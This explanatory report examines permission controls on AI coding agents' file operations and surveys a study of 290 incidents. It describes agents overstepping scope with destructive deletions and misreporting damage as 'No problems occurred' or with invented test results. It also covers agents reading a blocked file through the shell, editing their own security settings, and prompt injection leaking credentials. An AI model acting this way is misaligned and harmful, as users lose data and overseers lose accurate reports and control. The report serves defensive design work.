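# Permission controls on file operations for autonomous software agents

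## How an agent changes a file and where a permission check can stand

A software agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor are the most widely used kind, but people also use agents to sort documents, analyse data and administer computers. Many agents run on the user's machine and work directly on the files there. Permission controls determine which of an agent's actions run immediately, which wait for consent and which are blocked. These controls can be placed at several points between the model and the disk, and what they can catch depends largely on where they are placed.

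### One request, step by step

Suppose a user starts an agent in a project folder and types "clean up this folder". The model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot read or change the files itself. A second program around it, called the harness, does that. Claude Code and Codex are both harnesses. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the exchange between model and harness as a loop, which for this request would run roughly as follows.

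1. The harness sends the model a prompt: the user's request, some standing instructions, the name of the current folder and a description of each available tool.
2. The model returns either a closing message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for a single action. Here it probably asks for a list of the files.
3. The harness decides whether the call may run. It can consult permission rules (stored instructions to allow, ask about or deny a class of actions), or show the user a permission prompt and wait for an answer. It can also hand the decision to an automated reviewer, which is how recent versions of Claude Code start unless the user chooses otherwise, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.
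4. If the call may run, the tool asks the operating system to open, write, rename or remove something. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks the rights of the account behind the request and either complies or returns an error.
5. The harness appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again.

On the second pass, the model has a list of file names and may request a command to delete those that look like leftovers. That choice is a guess based on the names unless the model also reads the files. The loop can repeat hundreds of times before the model stops requesting tools and writes something like "I have tidied the folder".

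Bolin points out that the main output of a software agent is often the set of files it has changed, and that the closing message is only the model's account of them. That account can be wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of public reports of file damage by agents, cites one agent that announced "No problems occurred" just after it had erased a file.

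The prompt can also contain rules. Codex, for instance, tells the model which folders it may write to and when to ask the user for permission. Such rules influence what the model requests but don't control what the harness runs, so a user who types "leave the invoices alone" has not blocked changes to them. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code makes the same distinction and says that the harness enforces permission rules. Instructions can also be lost during a long session. A model can take in only so much text at once, so harnesses replace a long conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may not survive this.

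### Built-in tools and the shell

An agent has two main routes to a user's files. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* compares them because a control on one does not automatically cover the other.

One way an agent can change a file is through the harness's own file tools. Claude Code's Edit tool takes a file, a passage to find and its replacement. Anthropic designed it to refuse the edit if the old passage does not appear exactly as written, or if it appears more than once and the call does not specify replacing every instance. The harness has the file's name and the exact change before anything is written to disk, so it can apply a rule to that path or show the user the proposed change.

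The other route is the shell, the program that runs typed commands. The harness receives a line of text, starts a separate process to execute it and collects the output. That process can start further processes. The harness does not perform the file operations itself, and the text of the command may reveal little about them. Zhong and colleagues note that a prompt to approve `python3 setup.py` looks routine, yet approval covers any code in the script. Many commands can delete the same file, and what a command does can vary with its arguments and the environment it runs in.

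Agents need the shell, though doing without it would be simpler. Built-in tools cover a short, fixed list of operations, while real work involves running tests, compilers and version control. Even deletion is often missing from the list. Of the six harnesses that Zhong and colleagues compared, only Cursor has a built-in tool named for deleting files. In the others, an agent asked to clean up a folder will tend to use a shell command.

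Harness makers have tried to extend their file rules beyond the built-in tools. In Claude Code, a rule that denies access to a file also applies to common shell commands that the harness recognises as reading or writing a named file. It does not apply to a script that opens the file itself. Anthropic tells users that a rule on command text covers the form the model usually produces and is not a security boundary around the program.

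Agents can also reach data through outside services, commonly by using MCP servers. These programs offer a service's functions to an agent as tools under a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Codex runs its shell commands in a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on what a process can reach, but Bolin explains that this sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. Confining the shell to one folder therefore does not stop the agent from deleting pages in a company's document store through an MCP server.

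### Whose rights the agent holds

The operating system runs its own permission check. On Linux, each process has a user ID and a set of group IDs, and the kernel uses them to determine which files the process may access. According to the Linux manual page *credentials(7)*, a new process inherits copies of its parent's IDs. If the user starts the harness, the harness starts a shell, and the shell starts a delete command, all three normally have the user's ID, so the agent can do whatever the user could do from the command line.

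On Unix-like systems, which include Linux and macOS, a file's name is an entry in a directory, and deleting the file removes that entry. The kernel therefore requires write permission on the directory, not on the file. Linux man-pages' *unlink(2)* documents this rule for Linux, and Linux man-pages' *unlink(3p)* documents it for POSIX, the common standard for such systems. Marking a contract read-only protects its text from a careless overwrite, but a process with write access to the directory can still delete it. The system frees the file's space once its last name is gone and no program has it open.

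One exception is a directory's "sticky bit", which stops users from deleting each other's files in a shared folder. Only the file's owner, the directory's owner or a privileged process may then remove an entry. This doesn't stop an agent, because the agent's process carries the owner's ID. Marking a file as immutable does, since the kernel then refuses to delete it even for the owner, but few people would want to work that way with files they edit every day.

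*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations. The paper is mainly about shared computers, where the task is to keep one person's data from another. File permissions do that well, but on a personal computer the user and the user's agent are a single principal. If the agent deletes a folder of the user's photographs, the kernel treats the deletion as the owner's own and allows it.

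A text editor also runs with all of its user's rights, but hardly anyone worries about it because programmers decided in advance what it does with those rights. An agent instead composes its commands while it runs, partly in response to text that strangers may have written.

### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder also stated the principle of least privilege, which most later remedies follow. Every program and every user should work with only the rights the job requires, to limit the damage from an accident or error. For the folder clean-up, the agent needs to list, read and delete files in that folder. It doesn't need the user's mail archive or the keys that log her in to other machines, and it probably doesn't need the network.

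This is hard to apply to agents because nobody knows beforehand exactly what a job will require. Zhong and colleagues found that agents have legitimate reasons to access files outside the project folder, because programs read configuration files from the user's home directory and package managers, which install software components, write to shared locations. If the limits are too tight, the work stalls and some users turn the protection off.

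Access limits alone cannot prevent every harmful deletion. An agent cleaning up a folder must be able to delete files in it, including files that should be kept. Least privilege can protect the rest of the disk, but it provides no way to distinguish an old draft from the only copy of a contract. The course slides in UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing* therefore treat what the agent can access and when it must stop and ask as two separate decisions.

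### Where a check can stand

Between the model's request and its effect there are four places to put a check, and each has different information to work with.

| Place | What a check there can use | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The user's request, the conversation so far, the text of each tool call | The effects of a shell command once it is running |
| Operating system | The process, its account, the files and network addresses it tries to reach | The task, and whether this access serves it |
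| File system | The path and type of every file operation, whichever command caused it | The user's purpose, and any effect outside the files |
| Remote service | The account or access token behind a request, and the records it would change | The conversation, and anything on the user's computer |

An example from Zhong and colleagues shows how much the position of a permission check matters. An agent runs a standard build command on a project that includes a malicious component, and the component's build script reads the user's private login key and alters her shell configuration. The harness receives only a familiar command that a sensible person would approve, while the file system receives a build job's request to read a login key, which is plainly suspicious. Zhong and colleagues use cases like this to argue for moving control into the file system. The argument is convincing for hidden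 effects but weaker for intent. A file system can detect that eleven files in the project folder are about to be deleted, but the harness holds the conversation that would settle whether the user wanted that.

The position of a check also affects whether it can wait until after the agent acts. A file system can hold an agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them, so the user can still usefully review deletions afterward. A check on reading has to come first, because an agent's reading of a password cannot be undone. Most actions on remote systems also need to be checked first. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before its editing tools change it, but Anthropic notes that it has no such copies for databases or deployed software, and leaves those to permission rules and modes.

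### Why an agent might do harm

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the company's automated reviewer, gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

The agent may be overeager, understanding the goal but going further towards it than the user would approve. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning lines of development in a version-control system. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only her local copies.

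An agent may make an honest mistake about which files an action will affect. For example, in one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named with a single tilde, which is the shell's shorthand for the user's home directory. The agent did not mark the character as literal, so it deleted the home directory.

An attacker may have planted instructions in material that the agent reads, which is known as prompt injection. Security researchers have reported a case in which text on a web page led an agent to leak credentials without the user noticing. A file in the folder to be cleaned up could also contain such text.

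Or the model may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic gives no real case. When it published the article, the reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice. That statement does not cover later models. A hypothetical example is an agent that deletes the log of its own actions during the clean-up and describes the log as clutter.

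The list covers only model failures. Zhong and colleagues also trace damage to gaps in harnesses' checks and to users who approved commands they could not understand.

Anthropic concludes that the action should be blocked whichever of the four reasons is behind it. That makes sense at the moment of execution, since a deleted folder is gone regardless of the cause. But different evidence exposes each reason. The branch deletion looks wrong only when someone compares it with what the user asked for, so a check in the harness has a better chance of catching it. The tilde command was a reasonable response to its task, but the list of files it would remove makes the error obvious. With planted instructions or a misaligned model, whoever has to approve a command can rely very little on the agent's explanation of it, because whatever corrupted the command may have shaped the explanation too.

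## How agents have damaged and deleted files

Most evidence of agents damaging files comes from complaints posted online. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 such reports from February 2024 to March 2026 for what they describe as the first systematic study of the problem. They left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). The reports cover 13 harnesses, led by Claude Code (97), Codex (61), Cursor (37), Gemini (32) and Copilot (28).

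The study sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits, in which someone demonstrated a way to attack, and 83 weaknesses, which are flaws with no demonstrated impact. Not all 290 reports describe damage, and some complain of too much protection. In one, Claude Code kept asking about every edit after the user had chosen to allow them all.

The researchers first read 100 of the reports and defined categories of impact and cause. An agent then labelled all 290, and its labels served as a check on the first 100 and a draft for the rest. The researchers reviewed these labels and refined the definitions as they went. They don't report how often the agent agreed with them, so small differences between categories deserve little weight.

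### What happened to the files

Among the 207 incidents and exploits, overwriting was the most common harm (44%), followed by deletion (39%) and leaked secrets (17%). These percentages exclude reports where the harm is unknown. A control that checks only for deletions would miss the overwrites, in which agents replaced working code with placeholders, cut files to zero bytes or replaced real data with generated data.

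Some agents have lost files by making a bad copy and then deleting the original. In one report, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general computer work, copied legal documents that a user kept in iCloud, Apple's online storage. The files it copied were zero-byte placeholders. It then deleted the originals, losing 110 documents.

In 42% of the reports, harm extended beyond the project folder to system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets (13%). In the other 58%, it stayed inside the folder that the user had opened to the agent. Confining an agent to its project folder could therefore have prevented harm in fewer than half of the reports, unless the limits also restricted what the agent could do inside that folder.

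In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it acknowledged the damage and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results or made-up recovery steps. Users noticed the damage at once in 83% of cases and later in 10%. They never noticed in the other 8%, and those cases are known only because security researchers reported them. The true share of unnoticed cases is probably higher, since users don't report damage they don't know about.

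Of the losses whose outcome is known, 40% could not be fully recovered, with 23% lost entirely and 17% lost in part. The partial losses included work that the user had not yet committed (saved to the project's version history). Another 31% of the losses were easy to reverse, often with a single version-control command, and 29% took substantial effort to reverse, such as restoring from backups.

### What caused the damage

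Zhong and colleagues used all 290 reports to analyze causes. The model contributed to 168, the harness to 218 and the user's review of requests to 105. These groups overlap because it often takes more than one failure to cause damage. For example, the model requests the wrong action, and then nothing stops it. The types of cause within each group also overlap.

| Where the failure lay | Type | Reports | Example |
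|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Wrong action | 130 | During a folder reorganisation, an agent deleted years of teaching resources instead of archiving them |
| Model | Instructions not followed | 56 | An agent permanently deleted three days of set-aside work with a command that the user's standing instructions prohibited |
| Model | Prompt injection | 21 | Planted instructions led an agent to give an attacker lasting access to the machine |
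| Harness | Failed protection | 147 | The harness refused to open a file with its own tool, and the agent read it through the shell |
| Harness | Rigid policy | 130 | A user turned off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicates, and it later deleted 90% of the project |
| User | Automatic approval | 80 | Users chose a mode that runs every action unasked, to avoid answering hundreds of prompts |
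| User | Uninformative prompt | 31 | To replace one word in a file, Codex asked the user to approve a script full of error handling |

"Wrong action" covers several kinds of error. In 76 reports, the model pursued a goal the user hadn't set. In 50, it understood the task but went beyond its scope. For example, one user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. In 27 reports, the model used a tool incorrectly. In one of these, a command with faulty quotation marks wiped an entire drive.

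Standing instructions failed mainly because the model ignored them (38 reports) or because they had dropped out of its context when the harness condensed a long session (28 reports). The agent that deleted the set-aside work wrote that it tends to "skip the step of checking the rules". A better model might do that less often, but it still couldn't follow instructions that were no longer in its context.

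Among the harness failures, 77 reports involve the gap between built-in file tools and the shell, and 52 involve filters that allow or block a command based on its text. Another 41 involve sandboxes that were too restrictive for the work or that left project files exposed. Sandboxes blocked test suites and software builds, and harnesses then offered to rerun the failed commands without a sandbox. After repeated offers, some users turned the sandbox off.

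The harness has the highest count of the three, but including exploits and weaknesses raises that count because they tend to be discoveries about harnesses. Even if all 132 of them involved a harness failure, 86 of the 158 confirmed incidents would have to involve one too, which is more than half.

Classifying an incident as a harness failure is also partly a judgement. When a model deletes the wrong folder and the harness allows it, one reader may blame the model and another the missing check. Zhong and colleagues' categories suit their argument for YoloFS, their own file system, which they present in the same paper as a remedy for missing checks. This doesn't make the labels wrong, but another team might have defined the categories differently.

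Leaving permission prompts on did not always prevent damage. In October 2025 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted every file he owned on an Ubuntu system. According to Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, he had left the prompts on, but the permission system failed to detect the danger before he approved the command. The 290-report study also covers this case and notes that the logs did not capture the exact command, so it is hard to say what a prompt could have shown him.

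### Limits of the evidence

These reports cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm per session, because nobody has counted the sessions that went well. With millions of users, 158 incidents could mean that the risk in any one session is tiny. The reported incidents could also be a small fraction of the real losses, because many people who lose an afternoon's work will just redo it without filing a report.

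The counts are also a poor basis for ranking the harnesses. Claude Code accounts for a third of the reports, which may reflect how many people use it and how readily they post on its public issue tracker. The study concentrates on local files and has little information about company databases like those that agents deleted in the PocketOS and Replit cases.

A report from early 2024 also counts the same as one from March 2026, although models and harnesses changed a great deal in between. Both have changed again since, but complaints have continued with newer models. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* described an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup. Another Tom's Hardware article, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*,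 reported the loss of a year of lecture notes. Such stories can't show whether these accidents are becoming rarer.

People sometimes blame an agent for damage that another program caused. In March 2026, a developer reported on GitHub that Claude Code was destroying uncommitted work. According to an update quoted on Hacker News, the cause was a tool that the developer had built and was testing on the same machine, which kept resetting the project folder to match the remote copy.

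### The family photographs

In early 2026 the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, the agent asked whether it could delete "temporary Microsoft Office files", and Davidov agreed. The agent then deleted a folder holding about 15 years of family photographs. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that there were more than 15,000.

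The user read the agent's permission prompt and gave a sensible answer, but his consent covered Office files, not the photos that were lost. In *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, Landymore quotes the agent's explanation from a screenshot. Its script had run a delete command on "what it thought was a separate empty folder", which was in fact the existing photo folder.

If that explanation is right, the photographs were lost in a separate step of the reorganisation, and the agent never mistook them for Office files. It is unclear whether Davidov saw any prompt for that step. A prompt that repeated the agent's mistake would have described the folder as empty. Checking the folder's contents just before the deletion would have had a much better chance of catching the error. But the only source for this explanation is the model's own account.

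Davidov recovered the photographs through a feature that Apple's support staff pointed him to. Deleting files from the command line bypasses the Mac's Trash, and he hadn't found the photographs in iCloud either. According to Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com*, users have 30 days to retrieve deleted files, provided that nobody has permanently removed them. If the family had noticed the loss two months later, they probably couldn't have recovered the photographs this way.

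The story rests on Davidov's own posts and his screenshot. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* accordingly records it as an allegation.

### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

The second case also depends on one person's word. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, published on 25 September 2026, relays a developer's since-deleted Reddit post, which said that Claude Code had erased 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the project was software for analysing historical stock-options data, and the agent had completed most of its other repair tasks.

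Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives a fuller account of what went wrong. The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror (a second copy) of the project. The agent found that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so it wrote a replacement to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 directory junctions. A junction is a Windows link that looks like an ordinary folder but leads to a folder elsewhere on the disk. The new script left the junctions in place but followed them into the working project and deleted the files there.

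The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files. The developer said that 7,332 of them came from the old mirror and the other 48,218 from the live project. The script had finished by the time the agent told him that it had broken something.

The agent's job included replacing the mirror, and deleting the old copy was a reasonable way to do that, but Antipov had authorised nothing more. He does not say which permission mode he was using, so it is unknown whether he saw a prompt before the script ran. Any prompt would have described the removal of an outdated copy. To spot the danger, he would have had to know that the mirror contained junctions and work out from the code how the script treated them.

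Claude Code's built-in sandbox was not available, because on Windows it requires WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows. The sandbox might not have helped much anyway, since the agent's task was to repair the live project and it would presumably have needed permission to write to it. A list of the affected files could have exposed the error, because tens of thousands of them were outside the mirror.

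The deletion also damaged the project's version history, because Git, the version-control program, keeps that history in a folder inside the project. SC Media UK describes the history as unrecoverable, and the developer admitted that he had no up-to-date copy on a remote server. It is unclear how much of the project he later rebuilt. Antipov found no independent confirmation of the scale of the loss.

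### The television series

According to the broadcaster, the third case did not involve an agent. On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had wiped the finished edit of the second season of the reality series *The Challenge Sverige*. The sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) summarises the report. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026), published the same day as the *Aftonbladet* report, described the AI claim as disputed.

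The broadcaster, TV4, then investigated and concluded that human error had caused the deletion and that AI had played no part, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). TV4 is not neutral, but its explanation comes from a named executive after an investigation, while the original claim came from anonymous sources. Unless better evidence appears, this case shouldn't be listed as damage by an agent.

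According to TV4, no agent was involved. A person with permission to delete the files did so by mistake, and the backup wasn't usable. If so, the case is an example of a failed backup, not of an agent with too much access. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, reports the same explanation and says that the season needs a complete re-edit. This is possible because the raw footage survived, but the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027.

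## Permission rules and prompts inside the agent application

The harness was a contributing factor in more of the 290 reports than either the model or the user's review. Its main controls are permission rules and, for actions the rules don't cover, permission prompts.

### How a harness decides on a tool call

Suppose the agent cleaning up a folder asks to run `rm old_draft.txt`, a shell command that deletes one file. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code handles such a request in the following steps, with some exceptions.

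1. The harness runs any hooks, which are small programs that users or companies add to inspect tool calls. A hook can refuse the call. If it approves, the harness still checks the deny and ask rules.
2. The harness looks for a matching deny rule, such as one that covers every command starting with `rm`. A match blocks the call.
3. It looks for a matching ask rule. A match produces a permission prompt, even if an allow rule also covers the command.
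4. It looks for a matching allow rule. A match lets the command run.
5. If no rule matches, the permission mode decides. This is a session-wide setting for how much the agent may do without asking.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes. They treat calls that no rule covers roughly like this:

| Mode | Editing a file in the project | Deleting a file there with `rm` |
|---|---|---|
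| Manual | Prompt | Prompt |
| Accept edits | Runs | Runs |
| Plan | Blocked until the user approves a plan | Automated reviewer or prompt |
| Auto | Runs | Automated reviewer |
| Don't ask | Refused | Refused |
| Bypass permissions | Runs | Runs |

In "accept edits" mode, the agent changes text in files without prompting the user. According to Anthropic, it also runs commands that delete, move or copy files inside the project folder. A user who turns the mode on to stop prompts about text changes therefore also allows deletions without a prompt.

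No allow rule can approve an `rm` command that targets the user's home directory, the project folder itself or a top-level system folder. Manual mode prompts for these commands, and "don't ask" mode refuses them. Even bypass mode prompts, although users can now turn that prompt off. Anthropic describes the check as a guard against model error, and it fits accidents like the misread tilde that deleted one user's home directory.

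The order of the steps matters more than how specific a rule is. If a deny rule covers every command for Amazon's cloud service, an allow rule for one harmless listing command has no effect. The order differs in other harnesses. Docker's agent, as documented in the company's *Permissions*, checks allow rules before ask rules. If a user has an ask rule for `git push`, which sends changes to a server, and an allow rule for all Git commands, Claude Code would prompt before a push, while Docker's agent would run it without prompting.

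Codex labels its rules "forbidden", "prompt" and "allow", and OpenAI's *Rules* explains that the strictest matching rule applies. These rules only control which commands may run outside the sandbox. A command that no rule matches can still run inside the sandbox, so a gap in the rules does less harm than in a harness without one.

Agents often chain several commands on one line. Claude Code splits the line and requires permission for each command, and a deny rule that matches any of them blocks the whole line. Without the split, an allow rule for a harmless command would also permit any command the model chained to it.

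Permission rules are themselves stored in files, which is a problem if the agent can edit them. Zhong and colleagues collected several reports in which an agent changed its editor's security settings. Claude Code therefore keeps a list of protected paths, including its own settings folder, Git's data and the shell's start-up files. Allow rules in settings files can't approve writes to these paths in advance, but bypass mode permits such writes. Codex makes its settings folder and Git's data read-only in its default sandbox.

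A downloaded project can also contain its own permission rules. Claude Code applies the project's deny and ask rules immediately, but applies its allow rules only after the user confirms that they trust the folder. Companies can distribute rules that their employees can't override. On a personal machine, however, a type of add-on that Anthropic calls a mod can approve a call that a deny rule would block.

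### What five harnesses allow by default

Zhong and colleagues compared the default policies of six harnesses. Some of those defaults have since changed, so the table below combines their findings with later documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor. The columns on edits and reads refer to the built-in file tools. All five harnesses in the table let the agent read files inside the project without asking.

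| Harness | Edits in the project | Reads outside it | Edits outside it | Deletions through the shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode (current default) | Run | Prompt the first time | Automated reviewer | Automated reviewer |
| Claude Code, Manual mode (earlier default) | Prompt | Prompt | Prompt | Prompt |
| Codex | Run | Prompt | Prompt | Generally run in the project, prompt outside |
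| Cursor | Run, except for configuration files | Run | Run | Sandbox in the project, automated reviewer outside |
| Gemini CLI | Prompt | Refused | Refused | Depends on 75 default command rules |
| Copilot in VS Code | Prompt | Refused | Refused | Depends on 122 default command rules |

Claude Code has changed the most since Zhong and colleagues recorded it asking before every write. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. It has since extended this default to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use its configuration for health data.

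Codex's row has changed less. Zhong and colleagues found that Codex refused edits outside the project, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says it asks for approval. They also found no way for users to set their own rules for particular paths. OpenAI's *Permissions* now describes named profiles that let users do this, and UT Austin's course slides list the profiles as a beta feature.

Codex also checks at launch whether the folder is under version control. If it isn't, Codex recommends a read-only setting in which the agent must ask before it edits anything. This distinction is sensible because a bad edit to committed code is easy to reverse, while a folder of photographs or contracts usually has no earlier versions to restore.

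Cursor had moved to automated review by June 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the company's documentation. On a security page, Cursor still said that terminal commands need the user's approval by default, which no longer describes the default mode well. Cursor describes all its modes on that page as "best-effort guardrails". Cursor is the most permissive of the five about reading. Its agent can read any file on the disk that the user can, unless the user chooses a stricter setting that requires approval for reads outside the project.

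The two rows of refusals come only from Zhong and colleagues and may be out of date. Google announced that it would move consumer users from Gemini CLI to a newer program, Antigravity CLI, in June 2026, and the defaults there may differ.

In three of the five harnesses, edits inside the project now run without a prompt, even though the harm in most of the reports occurred only there. Users depend on being able to undo these edits. Cursor saves the agent's changes to disk immediately and tells users to always use version control.

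The strict rows look safer than they are, because rules that block the built-in tools do not block shell commands. On Cursor's forum, a user reported that an agent had left the project and deleted the local Documents folder. According to a reply in the thread, *Critical incident*, Cursor's External-File Protection setting covers its editing tools but not deletions by terminal commands. Most people would expect a setting with that name to cover those deletions too.

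### Command text and effect

Harnesses control the shell by matching rules against the text of each command. A user who adds an ask rule for `rm` is worried about losing files. For two reasons, the command's text is a weak proxy for that risk.

One command can have many effects. The program `find` lists files, but with an extra option it deletes them. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a general allow rule for `find` therefore doesn't cover the forms that delete. Sometimes even the full text of a command doesn't determine its effect. A command to delete everything in the folder named by a variable depends on the variable's value when the command runs. If the variable is empty, the deletion starts from the root of the disk. Claude Code can't determine the value from the text, so it treats the command like an attempt to delete a system folder.

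Second, many commands can have the same effect. Zhong and colleagues list several ways to delete a file, including `rm`, `find` and a line of Python, and describe the alternatives as countless. A rule that names one of them doesn't cover the others, which remain subject to the permission mode. An agent can bypass a rule this way without bad intentions, since a competent programmer would also try another command if one failed.

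Harness makers have worked hard to narrow these gaps. Zhong and colleagues counted about 150 default command rules in Claude Code. Codex has 120 rules in 4,700 lines of code, and Copilot has 122 in 5,600. But these rule sets are large mostly because it is hard to work out a command's effect from its text. Claude Code prompts the user for approval when it can't fully parse a command, and always does so for commands longer than 10,000 characters.

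Codex splits a line into separate commands only if the line is simple. OpenAI explains that if the line contains a wildcard or a variable, Codex applies the rules to the whole script as one item. A rule that allows part of the line then doesn't match, which is the cautious result. But a rule that forbids part of it presumably wouldn't match either, leaving the user to rely on the sandbox.

Rules on paths come closer to what users care about. In Claude Code, a rule can deny edits to a folder, and the harness also applies it when a shell command redirects its output to a file there. For links, the harness checks both the path the agent named and the file it leads to. This includes Windows junctions, the kind of link that led Antipov's replacement script into his live project. The check would probably not have saved his files, because the script found and deleted them itself and the harness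 never received their paths.

Users can also write rules about the consequences of an action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a system in which users set rules for categories such as "delete something" or "spend money", and a language model assigns each tool to categories based on its name and description. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the instructions, the model's main label matched human judgement 90% of the time, and its full set of labels matched 69% of the time. The test set deliberately included ambiguous tools. The system works best for tools with one clear purpose, like sending an email. Because it classifies the tool rather than each call, it would be of little use for a shell, which can do almost anything.

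### "Don't ask again"

When a user chooses "don't ask again" at a permission prompt, the harness turns that choice into a rule. Most users create rules this way rather than writing them from scratch.

Zhong and colleagues show what can go wrong with an example from Codex. A user asked the agent to replace the word "hello" in a file one folder above the project. Codex proposed a shell script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word using `sed -i`, and then searched the file for the result. The `sed -i` command edits text and saves it over the original. The user could approve the script once or tell Codex not to ask again for `sed -i`.

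That second option is much too broad. The user has seen a change to one word in one file, but the stored rule would cover any edit that `sed -i` can make to any file. It is also too narrow, because if the agent later makes the same replacement with a line of Python, the rule won't match and the user will get another prompt. Storing the entire script would be safer but almost useless, since the model would probably write it differently next time.

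The user most likely meant to let the agent edit this file, or perhaps files in that folder, which no rule about `sed` can express.

How long the rule lasts also varies. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, "don't ask again" in Claude Code lasts until the end of the session for a file edit, but permanently within that repository for a shell command. Codex saves an approved command in the user's personal settings, so the approval also covers future runs in other projects.

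Anthropic has tried to make the choice more transparent. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only if the prompt can show everything the option would allow. In Anthropic's example, a prompt for `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, offers to allow all commands that start with those words. This accurately describes the commands, but the user is also approving any code the tests later contain. No prompt could show that code in advance, because the agent can edit the tests.

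### The rules people store

Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had manually created an allow rule for the shell. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for a whole interpreter, such as Python or Node.

The Python interpreter runs whatever Python code it is given, so a rule that allows every command starting with `python` approves any Python program the model writes, including one that deletes files. Anthropic considers such rules "essentially equivalent" to allowing the shell outright.

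It is unclear whether the 43% is a share of all active users or only of those with a shell rule. In the first case, nearly everyone with a shell rule had one that barely restricts anything. In the second, the figure is about 21% of all active users. Either way, a large minority had stored rules that would allow most damaging commands without a prompt.

A quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Anthropic recommends the bypass mode for isolated containers, where it may be a reasonable choice. The figures don't separate those sessions from ones on an ordinary laptop, so they don't show how many users were careless. Anthropic published them as part of its case for auto mode, which sets the broadest allow rules aside while it is on.

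I would expect people to write broad rules because narrow ones don't work well enough.

 

If a rule allows only one exact Python command, the application prompts the user again whenever the model changes that command, while a rule that allows all Python commands ends these prompts.

People new to such rules may behave differently. In Yan's experiment with 113 people without a software background, one group set a standing rule for each of four consequences before supervising a simulated day of agent actions. They chose "ask", which leaves each decision until the action comes up, for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules still reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, partly because some actions fell outside the four categories and ran automatically. These participants were new to the system, whereas many Claude Code users had been answering its prompts for months.

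### Enforced rules and written requests

Many teams also put instructions for agents in a text file in the project, usually named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. A line such as "never delete migration files" is only a request to the model, like the rest of the prompt, even though it reads like a deny rule. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, says the most persistent error in current practice is believing that such a line constrains an agent.

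Yan recounts a case in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it did not stop when she told it to. An ask rule on the email service's delete function would have made the harness wait for her answer, regardless of how the model interpreted her instruction.

Claude Code's auto mode gives limits stated in conversation somewhat more force, because its automated reviewer treats a message like "don't push" as a reason to block pushes. However, Anthropic warns that the reviewer finds these limits by rereading the conversation, so they can be lost in a long session like any other instruction. It recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

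*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tests the effect of a rules file. Dhuri, an independent researcher, registered the hypotheses and analysis code before the experiment. Four agents worked on small programming projects: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (an open-source harness, running a DeepSeek model). Each project had either no rules file, a one-page rules file or a neutral file of similar length. Dhuri turned off all permission prompts to test the file on its own.

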